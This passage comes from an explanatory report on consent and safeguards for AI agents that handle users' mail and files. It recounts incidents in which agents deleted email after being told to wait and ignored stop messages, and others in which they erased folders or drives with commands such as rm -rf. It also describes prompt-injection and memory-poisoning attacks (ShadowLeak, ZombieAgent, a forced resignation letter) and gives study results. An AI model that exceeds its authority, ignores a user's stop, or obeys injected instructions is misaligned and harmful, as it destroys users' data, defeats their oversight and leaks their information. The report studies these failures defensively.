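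The researchers recruited these people mainly through a Dutch law faculty, and nobody had used the product they were discussing. Their responses can't show how common these views are, but they do show what even a correct prediction leaves out.

### Whether a predicted yes is consent

Suppose the woman's landlord has asked to come in ten times and she has agreed every time. Then, while she is out, he lets himself in without asking. He may be right that she would have agreed, but she didn't, and she could reasonably be angry. Consent is something a person does, and even an accurate prediction is only evidence of what she would do.

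When an assistant predicts a user's answer instead of asking her, she loses the chance to learn what is about to happen and to refuse for a reason that isn't in her history, such as an argument with her landlord that morning. If the prediction comes from collaborative filtering, the assistant would be sharing her data partly because other people with similar answers shared theirs. This seems to fall well short of the clear affirmative action that the GDPR requires for consent.

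Defenders of prediction can reply that a habitual click is hardly consent either. In Anthropic's study, 86% of testers approved a command they would presumably have refused if they had read it. Their clicks were affirmative but uninformed. A company could also use such a click against a user by pointing out that she approved the action. A prediction that took her preferences into account might well follow her wishes more closely than a click she made without thinking.

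The reply is right that people approve requests out of habit, but that doesn't turn a prediction into consent. Habitual approval shows that a badly designed request can fail to obtain consent, which is a reason to design requests better and make fewer of them. The reply also omits the value of being able to refuse. Users reject 3% of Claude Code's requests, and some of those rejections presumably matter a great deal.

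A better defence is that the user can consent to the assistant acting on its predictions. A woman who tells her husband to order for her while she parks the car has agreed to eat what he chooses, within reason, and he doesn't need to check each dish with her. Similarly, she could tell an assistant to share her calendar with travel apps whenever it predicts that she would agree. Her consent would then come from the instruction, and the prediction would only help carry it out. This defence is convincing only if she knows roughly what the instruction covers, can see afterwards what the assistant did, and can end the arrangement.

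In Wu and colleagues' study, participants were training MIRA to decide for them, but they gave it a standing yes or no for fewer than half of the requests and explicitly kept the decision for the rest. An assistant that predicted "yes" to a request they had kept for themselves and went ahead would be overriding their instruction, even if the prediction was correct.

It is also hard for software to tell how much a past approval covers. Anthropic instructs the model behind auto mode to treat anything the assistant decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (versions of a program) is not supposed to authorise deleting them in bulk. In an early test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, the model still let 17% through. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the model had identified the action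 as dangerous but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as covering it. The sample is small and the system has changed since, but this is the mistake that critics of predicted consent would expect.

Predicting a refusal doesn't raise the same objection, because the assistant doesn't need her consent to leave her data alone. It could therefore ask her whenever it predicts a refusal. With the full-history error rates above, she would answer about 18 questions a day instead of 50, and there would be no needless refusals as long as she answered carefully. The 16 wrongful disclosures a week would remain, because those occur when the model wrongly predicts approval. Wu and colleagues suggest not using prediction for the types of data on which people disagree most, which should prevent some of the worst disclosures.

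For the rest, the assistant could use its prediction to propose a rule, much as Fleming and Cohen's mail agent did in 1998. After the woman has twice given the swimming club her daughter's name for a competition, the assistant might ask whether it may do so for every competition this season. She would be more likely to read that question than a dozen separate ones. If she says yes, the assistant has her permission for those competitions and no longer needs to predict it.

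## The OpenClaw inbox deletion of February 2026

Summer Yue told her AI assistant to wait for her approval, but it deleted emails anyway. Yue is Director of Alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs; alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The assistant was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as designed to take the initiative without being prompted.

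### From the toy inbox to the real one

Yue had used OpenClaw successfully for weeks on what she called a "toy inbox" before she gave it real accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail in some of those accounts when she asked it to check another, which held her personal email. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced her posts about what followed. She had asked the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to".

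The agent started running commands that searched the inbox and moved mail to the trash. Yue's screenshot includes the agent's comments alongside the commands. One comment, headed "Nuclear option", described trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Another described looping until all the old mail was gone.

Yue was following this on her phone. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she asked the agent what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it did not. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed all the processes. Afterwards the agent replied that she was right to be upset and that it had saved a rule to its memory to show the plan and get explicit approval before executing.

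### How many messages went

Most reports put the number of deleted emails in the hundreds, including Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent trashed and archived hundreds, so some of the messages had only left the inbox. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* says thousands, which may be the size of the inbox rather than the number of deletions. "Hundreds" is the better figure, but Yue's quoted posts give no count.

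The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* classifies the case as actual harm, but an AI system wrote that summary from news reports, so it isn't independent evidence.

Yue could probably have recovered the messages. The commands in her screenshot moved messages to the trash, where Gmail usually keeps them for 30 days. She doesn't say in her quoted posts whether she restored them. The archived messages stayed in her account, but she would have had to separate them from those she had archived herself.

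### How context compaction works

Yue blamed context compaction, in which a program replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* explains that the system's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the whole message history, including every command and its result, count towards the limit. When an agent sorts mail, the emails it reads make up most of that text.

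VelvetShark's *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, a guide by one of the project's maintainers, describes the process for a window of 200,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

1. Near the limit, at about 176,000 tokens on the default settings, OpenClaw silently prompts the model to save anything important to files.
2. OpenClaw condenses the older part of the conversation into a summary. Roughly the last 20,000 tokens stay as they were.
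3. The summary replaces the older messages. They remain in a transcript on the computer, but the model no longer sees them.
4. The model continues from the summary, the recent messages and the user's instruction files, which OpenClaw loads again from disk.

If one large batch of results overflows the window before the first step, OpenClaw compresses everything at once and skips the saving.

If each email takes up 500 tokens, a test inbox of 60 messages would need 30,000 tokens, well below the limit. An inbox of 3,000 messages would need 1.5 million, so the agent would have to compact about ten times to get through it. If each summary had a 95% chance of preserving a particular instruction, that instruction would survive all ten only about 60% of the time.

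A summary can omit a condition without containing anything false. An invented example is "Cleaning up old mail across the user's accounts. Personal inbox: 330 messages reviewed, keep list saved. Next: the rest." The goal comes up in almost every step of the session, but a summary could easily leave out the condition, which comes up once at the beginning and has made no difference so far because the agent has only been reading. Yue's agent was also allowed to archive mail in her other accounts, so a summary that merged the two jobs would have extended that permission to her personal inbox.

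One version of OpenClaw's documentation describes a default setting that preserves identifiers, such as file or message numbers, in summaries. It describes no similar setting for the user's conditions. A summary could therefore include exactly which messages the agent had planned to trash but omit the user's instruction to ask first.

A user is also less likely to notice a lost condition than a lost goal. An agent that has lost its goal will probably stall or ask what to do next, whereas one that has lost a condition keeps working and does more than the condition allowed. According to its documentation (OpenClaw, 2026), in mid-February OpenClaw displayed a notice when compaction finished in "verbose mode", an optional setting that shows internal messages. The notice didn't show what the summary had left out.

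### What Yue saw and what she inferred

Yue's screenshot shows the trash commands and the failed stop messages. She inferred that the instruction was lost. That fits what happened, but confirming it would require the summary, which neither she nor the developers appear to have published.

A leftover instruction or a software bug could also have caused the deletion. OpenClaw reads standing instructions from text files, and before the incident Yue had deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in hers. She said she might have missed one, and that this was "the part I haven't figured out yet". VelvetShark mentions that the developers fixed several compaction bugs in late February, so Yue may have been running a version that still had them. The agent's admission does little to identify the cause, because Yue's question had already told it what it had done wrong.

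The model may also have had the instruction in its context and failed to follow it, as older models did with some users' preferences in a test described earlier. The user can't tell from the model's behavior whether this happened or the instruction was lost.

A lost instruction also does not explain the last three minutes. When Yue wrote "Do not do that", her message was among the newest in the session, and compaction leaves the newest messages intact.

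### Why her messages didn't stop it

OpenClaw has a stop control that doesn't depend on the model. The program compares each incoming message with a list of stop phrases and, if the whole message matches one, ends the run. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that before the incident the list consisted of "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The command "/stop" also worked.

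| Time | What Yue wrote | Stop command before the change? | Stop command in version 2026.2.24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 pm | A question about what it was doing | No | No |
| 6:01 pm | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 pm | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 pm | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

People later pointed out to Yue that "stop" on its own would have worked. OpenClaw treated her orders as ordinary conversation because they included other words.

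OpenClaw's current documentation page *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* says that an ordinary message sent during a run guides the agent "at the next model boundary", meaning the next time the program calls the model. A command already running would presumably finish first, and a loop that trashes mail until none is left could take a while. The February version may have handled such messages differently.

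The developers expanded the list of stop phrases in a release numbered for 24 February, the day after Yue's post. The release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) don't mention her, but three of the new phrases match her messages word for word. The program also began to accept stop words in several other languages, as well as exclamation marks. An early version of the change omitted "do not do that", but the developers added it before the release.

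This was a quick and useful repair, but the program still looks for exact phrases, and "stop deleting my emails" isn't one of them. Ending commands that run in the background takes a separate instruction. Users can now choose an "interrupt" setting that ends the current run when any new message arrives. This setting would have stopped Yue's agent at 6:00, when she had only asked a question. It would also end a long job whenever somebody added a harmless remark, which may be why it isn't the default.

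By September, the developers had gone a little further with OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), which lets people using certain OpenAI connections correct the agent's work while the model is still responding.

### An instruction and an enforced limit

Yue's instruction, "don't action until I tell you to," was a prompt, and as VelvetShark writes, "Prompts aren't enforcement." The instruction worked only while it stayed in the context window and the model followed it. The stop list is code, so it works regardless of what is in the context window, provided the user knows the phrases.

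| Safeguard | What enforces it | Would it have prevented the deletions? |
|---|---|---|
| A condition typed in chat | Nothing outside the model | No |
| The same condition in an instruction file | Nothing outside the model | Perhaps; it would have survived compaction |
| Read-only access to the inbox | Google | Yes |
| Approval for commands not on an allowed list | OpenClaw | Yes, unless the list already covered the mail program |
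| The message "stop" | OpenClaw | Only those still to come |
| A sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer | Software on the computer | No; the mail is on Google's servers |

Read-only access would have suited the job best, because Yue had asked only for suggestions and an assistant can make those with the `gmail.readonly` scope. Google would then have refused every trash command, whatever the summary contained. Permissions apply to one account at a time, so OpenClaw could have kept archiving email in her other accounts.

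An approval setting would have been less certain to prevent the deletion. OpenClaw's February release notes mention a mode that, judging by its name, runs commands on an allowed list and requires approval for the rest. The notes suggest that the list allows whole programs. If so, a user who had allowed the mail program so that the agent could search her inbox might also have allowed it to trash what it found. But if OpenClaw had required her approval, a request to trash everything older than a week or so would have been hard to misread. Approval fatigue is a serious problem with hundreds of small requests, but much less so with one.

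VelvetShark's main advice is to put lasting rules in files, which is worth doing but has gaps. OpenClaw cuts off any file longer than 20,000 characters, so a rule near the end of a long file may never reach the model. When the agent starts sub-agents to help with a task, they receive only two of the files. Yue's agent promised that "it won't happen again" and recorded its new rule in `MEMORY.md`, which sub-agents don't receive.

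Many users run OpenClaw with few enforced limits. According to a copy of its introductory page, its tools run directly on the host computer in the main session unless the user sets up a sandbox. James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that far too many people install it on their own devices without any isolation. Isolation wouldn't have protected Yue's mail, but it would help protect her files. Without it, a read-only scope is also weaker, because an agent with free access to a computer might find another way into the mailbox, such as a browser that is already logged in.

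### Why success on the toy inbox proved little

Yue later wrote that she "got overconfident" because the arrangement had worked for weeks. If she had run one session a day on the toy inbox for three weeks without a problem, those 21 sessions would be weak evidence of reliability even for that inbox, because they would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 13%.

The larger problem is that the sessions were all alike. If the toy inbox never filled the context window, the agent never compacted, so the sessions didn't test how it behaved after compaction. Running them for a year instead of a day would not have changed that. The gradual trust that Maes recommended for mail agents has the same weakness.

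Yue could have run a better test quickly. OpenClaw's `/compact` command triggers compaction at any time, so she could have given her instruction on the toy inbox, sent `/compact`, told the agent to carry on, and checked whether it still waited for her. She could also have tried to stop it from her phone. A failure would have been reason enough to keep the agent out of her real mail, though a single success wouldn't have proved it was safe.

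### User error or design fault

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", and Futurism's *Safety Last* describes software engineers grilling her for letting it happen. Tom's Hardware considered it "borderline guaranteed" that the agent would forget a condition given only in chat. VelvetShark calls compaction normal and blames workflows that rely on rules given in chat.

At Mobile World Congress, a technology fair in Barcelona, University of Southern California research professor Kate Crawford asked how anyone can delegate to these systems with confidence if Meta's own head of AI safety has problems with them (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). She calls companies' habit of blaming the algorithm when something goes wrong "accountability laundering." She wants an audit of everything an agent did, so that people can tell what failed and who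 was responsible.

Yue's job title is weaker evidence than Crawford suggests. Alignment research doesn't teach people the stop phrases of a particular program, and an expert may take more risks with a new tool than a cautious beginner would. But Crawford's question doesn't depend on the title. If compaction could surprise someone who knew what it was, a person who has never heard of it has little chance of writing a rule that survives it.

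Yue made the most avoidable mistake by letting the agent trash mail when its task only required reading it. She studies how such systems go wrong, so she had more warning than most people would. The stop list, however, was a design fault. Someone watching her mail disappear will type whatever comes to mind, and the developers showed that they could easily allow for that.

Responsibility for the lost condition is harder to divide. According to Ahmed, OpenClaw's makers promise in the first sentence of its website that it "clears your inbox", and users give it orders by chat. A user who adds a condition there is using the product as its makers intended, and nothing in the chat warns her that the condition may be lost. OpenClaw's code could have required confirmation before any bulk deletion. By the reasoning behind Horvitz's rule, one question covering hundreds of messages is almost always worth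 the interruption.

In the developers' defence, OpenClaw is open source, and its users install it themselves and choose how much access it gets. Its maintainers advise them to use permission gates as well as prompts. A company that sells a finished assistant to the public would find it harder to make that argument, because most of its customers will never open the settings.

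## Assistants that deleted files while tidying them

OpenClaw moved Summer Yue's mail to the trash, where it probably stayed recoverable for 30 days. Files on a computer often have less protection. An assistant that uses the terminal, where people type commands to the operating system, can erase a folder without putting it in the trash first. Several people had files erased this way in 2025 and 2026, some after asking the assistant only to tidy their folders.

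### The family photographs

In early February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov used Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for working with files on a user's computer, to organise his wife's desktop. Cowork prompted him for permission to delete some temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed. It then deleted a folder with 15 years of his wife's photographs, according to his post, quoted in the Indian Express article *I nearly had a heart attack*.

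Cowork seems to have deleted the photographs in a different step from the one Davidov approved. He wrote that it had been trying to rename something. According to Claude's explanation, in a screenshot quoted by Futurism, its script had run `rm -rf` on the existing "photos" folder, mistaking it for a separate, empty one. Claude gave this explanation after the event and it may be wrong, but it fits what Davidov found.

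`rm -rf` removes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The Mac also has a command, `rmdir`, that removes a folder only if it is empty. If the script had used `rmdir`, the command would have failed and the photographs would not have been deleted.

The files weren't in the trash, and iCloud, Apple's online storage, had already copied the new folder arrangement. Davidov's wife didn't use Apple's backup program, and recovery software found nothing. Apple then told him about an iCloud feature that keeps removed files for 30 days, and tens of thousands of files were loading when he wrote his post. He was lucky to notice within that time, since a family might not open a folder of old photographs for months.

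Anthropic's safety guide now states that Cowork can't permanently delete files until the user selects "Allow" in a permission prompt. A third-party copy from 10 February doesn't list this protection, but that doesn't establish when Anthropic introduced it. Davidov had already granted one request to delete files, so a second prompt would have helped only if it had covered the photo folder separately and named it.

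### The wiped drive

Tassos M., a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, wanted a program that would let him rate his pictures and sort them into folders by rating. He isn't a developer, so he used Antigravity, a Google tool in which an AI agent writes and runs the code. On 27 November 2025, nine days after Google announced the tool, the agent erased his entire D: drive.

The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that the user was running the agent in "Turbo mode", which lets it run commands without asking. According to the agent's message afterwards, the command was meant to clear the project's cache of temporary files but targeted the top of the drive instead of the project folder. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. On Windows, `/s` extends the deletion to everything inside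 the folder and `/q` turns off the confirmation prompt.

Neither Google nor Tassos appears to have explained publicly why the path was wrong. One possibility is a problem with quotation marks, which tell Windows where a folder's name begins and ends. If one program passes them to another that reads them differently, the path can be cut short, so a command meant for `D:\Sorter\cache` could run on `D:\`, the whole drive. *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a 2026 post by a user of another coding assistant, describes losing games and other files to the same command. Someone replied on the forum that the scenario was familiar and pointed to quoting on Windows.

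Tassos couldn't recover the deleted files, but he had most of them on another drive. He accepted part of the blame for trusting the tool and blamed its makers for the rest, because they had left out guardrails against obviously dangerous commands. That seems fair. He chose Turbo mode, but software hardly ever has a good reason to erase a whole drive to clear a cache, and Google could have blocked that command in every mode.

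Google told The Register that it was investigating. In July 2026, another user posted *CRITICAL BUG* on a Google forum, reporting that Antigravity had wiped his C: drive during a routine job of downloading and processing documents. The report is unverified, but if it is accurate, the problem continued for months after the investigation.

### Files moved into a folder that didn't exist

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at a cybersecurity company, asked Gemini CLI to move files from some coding experiments into a new folder. Gemini CLI is a Google assistant that works through the terminal. Gupta couldn't find the new folder on his desktop. After several failed searches, the assistant told him the command to create it had probably "failed silently", according to Slashdot.

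The assistant had carried on as if the folder existed. AI Incident Database reproduces an article that explains, from Gupta's own analysis, what happened next. If the destination of a Windows move command doesn't exist, Windows treats it as a new name for the file. With three invented files, the sequence would be:

1. The assistant moves `notes.txt` to "new project". There is no such folder, so `notes.txt` becomes a file called "new project".
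2. It moves `budget.xlsx` to "new project". This file takes the same name and overwrites the first.
3. It moves `plan.docx` in the same way, which destroys `budget.xlsx`.

Only the last file survived, under the wrong name. Gupta asked the assistant to undo the moves, but it couldn't, and the other files were permanently lost.

The assistant never ran a delete command, so a safeguard that monitors deletions, like the one Anthropic describes for Cowork, might not have detected the loss. The assistant could have prevented it by checking that the new folder existed before moving the first file.

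### A syllabus lost over lunch

In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, Claude reported that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and his class notes from 2023. It had found one wrong page number but hadn't corrected it, according to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*.

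Baude restored everything from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files. The Bengali-language newspaper Prothom Alo reported that he had not asked for anything to be reorganised and that the cause of the deletion was still unknown.

These cases help explain how such losses happen, but they can't establish how often, because people rarely post about a desktop that an assistant tidied without trouble.

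### Approving a description or approving an action

| User | What he asked for or agreed to | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Davidov | Organise the desktop; delete temporary Office files | Erased the photo folder |
| Tassos M. | Build a photo-sorting program, running commands without asking | Erased the drive |
| Gupta | Move files into a new folder | Overwrote all but one of them |
| Baude | Update page numbers | Deleted the syllabus and a set of class notes |

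Each man had agreed to a described task, and the assistant then did something different or much broader. Davidov's case is the clearest because he answered a specific question, whether the assistant could delete temporary Office files. The request was reasonable, and he would probably have given the same answer after careful thought. By his own account, he was shown nothing dangerous, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study of approval habits missed a dangerous command that was on the screen.

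Showing the user the exact command would help in some cases. A programmer who saw `rmdir /s /q d:\` would probably refuse it, but Tassos knew only a little about web programming and might not have understood it. Gupta's move commands would have looked correct to almost anyone, because the fault was a missing folder.

These users needed to see what would happen to their files. Before an assistant acts, ordinary software can check the disk and work out which files a command will remove, move or overwrite. Davidov could then have read "This will permanently delete the folder 'photos' and everything in it", which takes no technical knowledge to understand. The list of affected files should come from that software, because the model's own description may repeat its mistake. Claude had wrongly treated the folder as empty, so a summary it wrote would have contained the same error.

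The approval must also limit what the assistant does. If the user approves a list of 40 files, the software should act on only those 40 and stop if anything has changed since the approval.

Predicting which files will change is harder when the assistant writes a script, because the script can choose files while it runs. Software can't always identify those files from the code, so it may have to run the script on a copy of the files first and record what changes.

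### Why folders are hard to learn

All of these losses came from errors in carrying out a task. An assistant can run every command correctly and still organise someone's files badly, because it lacks information about what the arrangement means.

In an example from Anthropic, Cowork sorts more than 180 items on a desktop into five folders. The user can specify a folder structure and rules for what to keep, archive or delete. If she doesn't, the assistant has to infer them.

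Names are one source of error. In the woman's folder of house papers, a subfolder called "Old" might hold documents about her previous flat or about the old part of the house. "Ask Tom" makes sense only to her and Tom. A file called "lease FINAL" may be an earlier version of "lease FINAL signed", or the same text without the signatures. The assistant can read the documents, which helps with the lease, but it can't learn from them why she put six unrelated papers in one folder, perhaps because she needs them all for a meeting on Thursday.

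Software can detect that two files are identical, but that doesn't mean she needs only one. She may keep a copy of the lease with the house papers and another in a folder she shares with her accountant. If the assistant deletes the second copy to save space, the accountant loses access to it. A duplicate on another drive may be her only backup.

Other programs depend on where files are. Photo software often keeps a catalogue of where pictures are stored, along with the user's edits, and a spreadsheet may use a path to take figures from another file. If the assistant moves 3,000 photographs into folders by year, every photograph still exists, but the photo software can no longer find them, and the user may not notice until she opens it.

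An assistant can learn less from a user's behaviour with files than with mail. A mail assistant can check its predictions against her reactions to dozens of messages a day, but she might reorganise her folders only twice a year. The date she last opened a file is a poor guide to its value, since she may never open her insurance policy unless the house floods. She may also discover a mistake only when she looks for a tax receipt the following spring, and by then she may not connect it with the assistant.

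Some folders are hardly organized to begin with, so an assistant has little to disrupt. *I tried using Claude Cowork to organize 2,200 files in my Downloads* describes a folder with several years of duplicate files, outdated installers, forgotten screenshots and images with meaningless names. Almost any arrangement would improve such a folder, and few people would enjoy sorting it themselves. The writer still recommends making a backup first.

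A sensible assistant could sort Downloads freely and suggest a structure for the house papers, without renaming the existing folders there or deleting any of the papers. A misplaced paper is annoying, but she can usually find it with a search.

### Remedies and where they fail

The simplest remedy is to move files to the trash instead of deleting them. This would have saved Davidov's photographs and Tassos's drive, as long as the software also applied the rule to terminal commands, which normally bypass the trash. Gupta's files would still have been lost because they were overwritten, which leaves nothing to put in the trash. To prevent both problems, the company could deny a tidying assistant access to the terminal and give it only a few file tools that can't overwrite or permanently delete anything. Those tools should be enough for sorting documents, though a coding assistant could do little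 without a terminal.

A snapshot is a record of all the files on a disk at one moment. Modern systems can make one almost instantly because they don't copy everything, but keep the old data when something changes. If 2 GB of files change after the snapshot, it takes up roughly 2 GB. An assistant could make one automatically before each session, so that the user could restore anything it deleted, overwrote or misplaced.

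Snapshots also have drawbacks. If the assistant deletes 200 GB of old videos, the snapshot still holds them, so the space isn't freed until the user deletes the snapshot. Restoring the whole disk also discards any good work done since the snapshot, so the user needs a way to restore single folders. A snapshot on the same disk is lost if the disk fails, and an assistant with enough permissions could delete it.

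Programmers often rely on Git, a system that records successive versions of their files, but it stores this history in files that an assistant can also delete. In a September 2026 incident reported in TechRadar's *I broke something*, a coding assistant deleted about 48,000 working files and destroyed the stored history. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents. Synchronised storage has a related weakness because it copies deletions as well as new files. Davidov and Baude relied instead on old versions that Apple and Dropbox kept where the assistant could not reach them.

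The September user told the assistant to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven jobs went well. In the last, the testing copy contained 614 "junctions", which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere, in this case to the live files. The assistant followed them while clearing out the copy and removed about 55,550 files in under two minutes, when it should have removed only about 7,300. The user has since deleted his post, so the details are hard to check, but the mechanism is plausible. A copy protects the originals only if the assistant has no route back to them. The user also has to transfer the finished work to the real folder, and that step needs checking too.

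Restricting the assistant to one folder limits the damage to that folder. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* advises users to connect only the folders a task needs and to keep financial records and passwords out of them. With an enforced limit, Tassos would have lost at most his project. But an assistant can't tidy a desktop without access to it, so the limit doesn't protect the files the user wants organised. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* warns that Cowork can permanently delete files in any folder the user opens to it.

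A preview of every change addresses the fault in Davidov's approval most directly, but for large jobs it is too long to read. Suppose an assistant proposes 2,200 moves, three of which are serious mistakes. A user who reads 50 of them at random has about a 7% chance of seeing at least one of the three. Software can improve her chances by grouping the changes and starting with the riskiest, such as permanent deletions, overwritten files and changes to shared files. She could then approve 2,150 routine moves together and read the other 50.

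Testing a deletion safeguard can itself delete files. In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot had Claude write a script to clean up temporary files left by other agents. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete his home directory, which holds a user's personal files, though a dummy folder would have worked just as well. The script correctly identified the directory as dangerous to delete. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the test then used the same variable name for its own leftover files as for the home directory, so it deleted 700 GB when it cleaned up. Guillemot recovered most of the data from several sources but had no daily backup.

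For a household, the best combination is probably an automatic snapshot before the assistant starts, a backup it can't reach, and a short list of risky changes for the user to approve. None of these depends on the model understanding what the folders mean, and the snapshot and backup still work if the user approves the list without reading it.

### Undo as a substitute for asking

Researchers had proposed relying on undo before most of these products existed. In GoEX (2024), Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code beforehand. Their design lets the user inspect what a language model has done and keep or reverse it. For actions that can't be reversed, they proposed limiting the possible damage in advance.

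Undo suits file organisation well because a user can see within a minute whether a newly arranged folder makes sense, but can learn little from a list of 2,200 moves. It also reduces the number of approval requests, since a mistake does much less harm if she can reverse it. But undo works only while the old version exists, and a user who notices in spring that a tax receipt is missing may need a copy from the previous autumn. Old versions of personal files should therefore be kept for at least a year where storage allows.

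Restoring a mailbox to an earlier state does not unsend an email. Once a plumber has received a reply accepting his price, for example, restoring the user's mailbox to its state that morning would remove only the user's copy. Gmail's "Undo Send" works only because Gmail waits for up to 30 seconds before sending the message. An assistant could hold its replies for longer, perhaps until the evening, so that the user could look through them first.

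## When a message gives the assistant orders or plants a false preference

An assistant that reads email can carry out a stranger's wishes, because anyone who knows the user's address can send it text. If the assistant wrongly treats that text as an instruction, this is called a prompt injection. The weakness is hard to remove because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of her email as one run of text, and has to work out which parts come from her.

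### The resignation letter

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, the assistant sees web pages and clicks and types in them as the user would. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which the user's inbox contained a hostile email. The user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as authoritative, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of ever writing the reply.

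The attacker was another AI model, which OpenAI had trained to find such weaknesses. It could try a draft attack in a simulation, read how the agent reasoned about it, and revise the attack before using it. OpenAI hopes to find new attacks before outsiders do, because they can't see that reasoning. OpenAI used the results to train a more resistant agent and had released it to all Atlas users by the time it published the test.

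OpenAI advises users to give an agent specific tasks instead of telling it to review their email and do whatever is needed. This is sensible, but the user's request in the test was already specific. OpenAI also says its agents are designed to ask before sending an email, but its written account of the test doesn't mention the agent asking. If the agent had asked and shown the letter and the recipient, even a hurried user would probably have noticed something was wrong.

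### ShadowLeak

An assistant can also do harm without sending any email. In September 2025, the security company Radware published *ShadowLeak*, which describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that gathers material and writes reports. The researchers emailed a user who had connected Gmail to the tool and let it browse the web. The email contained instructions that a human reader wouldn't see. When the user asked for a report on the day's mail, the tool read that email along with a genuine one from the personnel department. It then sent an employee's name and address to a web server that an attacker would control.

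The agent did this on OpenAI's computers, so nothing appeared on the user's screen and an employer's security software would have had nothing to intercept. Radware's early attempts failed because the agent recognised them as malicious, but the final version worked every time in repeated tests. Radware sells protection against such attacks and doesn't say how many tests it ran, but OpenAI acknowledged the flaw.

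Radware reported it on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September. That month, Radware reported a new attack, ZombieAgent, which got around the strengthened protections. OpenAI fixed this one in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

Read-only access would have protected Summer Yue's mail from OpenClaw, but it would not have prevented ShadowLeak, because the agent only had to read the mailbox. The data left through the agent's web browser.

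### Whose instruction it was

The users in these tests had opted in by giving the assistant access to their mail and asking it to do a piece of work. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a user asks an agent to answer the overnight mail and an attacker's message leads it to share her bank statements. OpenAI notes that she "gave access to" this mailbox for the task. She gave that access so that the assistant could do her work, but the attacker decided what it did.

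A consent screen can't distinguish an out-of-office reply from a letter of resignation, or an email the user wanted from one that a message told the assistant to send. Google checks that the assistant's scopes cover the operation, and all of these count as sending email on the user's behalf.

Suppose a woman gives her cleaner a key, and a stranger leaves a note on the door asking the cleaner to put the television out on the pavement. If the cleaner obeys, the woman hasn't agreed to it, however broad the cleaner's duties are. Similarly, users who keep using an assistant after a warning about prompt injection haven't authorised what an injected instruction makes it do, even if they have accepted the risk. A company might argue that they did accept it, which could matter in deciding who pays for the loss, but few users could judge this risk.

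An attack also undermines the calculation behind Horvitz's rule, under which an assistant acts without asking when it is confident enough. The assistant's confidence is based on ordinary mail, where mistakes are accidental, but an attacker looks for a message on which the assistant will be confident and wrong.

### Preferences that somebody else planted

A prompt injection usually stops working when the session ends, unless the assistant has saved something from that session. The ZombieAgent attack let Radware plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, according to SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*.

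Ordinary businesses have tried something similar for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that were meant to influence what assistants remember. The companies worked in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. They mostly used "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which asks it to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores the second instruction, it will treat it as one of the "legitimate user preferences".

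Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and found that the attempts' effect varied between assistants and over time. A biased recommendation also does much less harm than a resignation, though the user is less likely to notice it.

A planted preference can direct actions too. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email falsely claiming that the user likes to have outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might also forward every later invoice, long after anyone last looked at the email.

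Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues measured each stage of such an attack in *Hidden in Memory* (2026). They added hostile text to documents such as news articles and legal filings, and checked whether six models stored a false memory about the user. In separate tests, they checked whether the memory came up in a later conversation and whether the model acted on it. The table shows the results for two models when the false memory was about actions, such as how to handle files, and the later task was related to it.

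| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored the false memory | 91.5% | 6.5% |
| Retrieved it for a related task | 96% | 94% |
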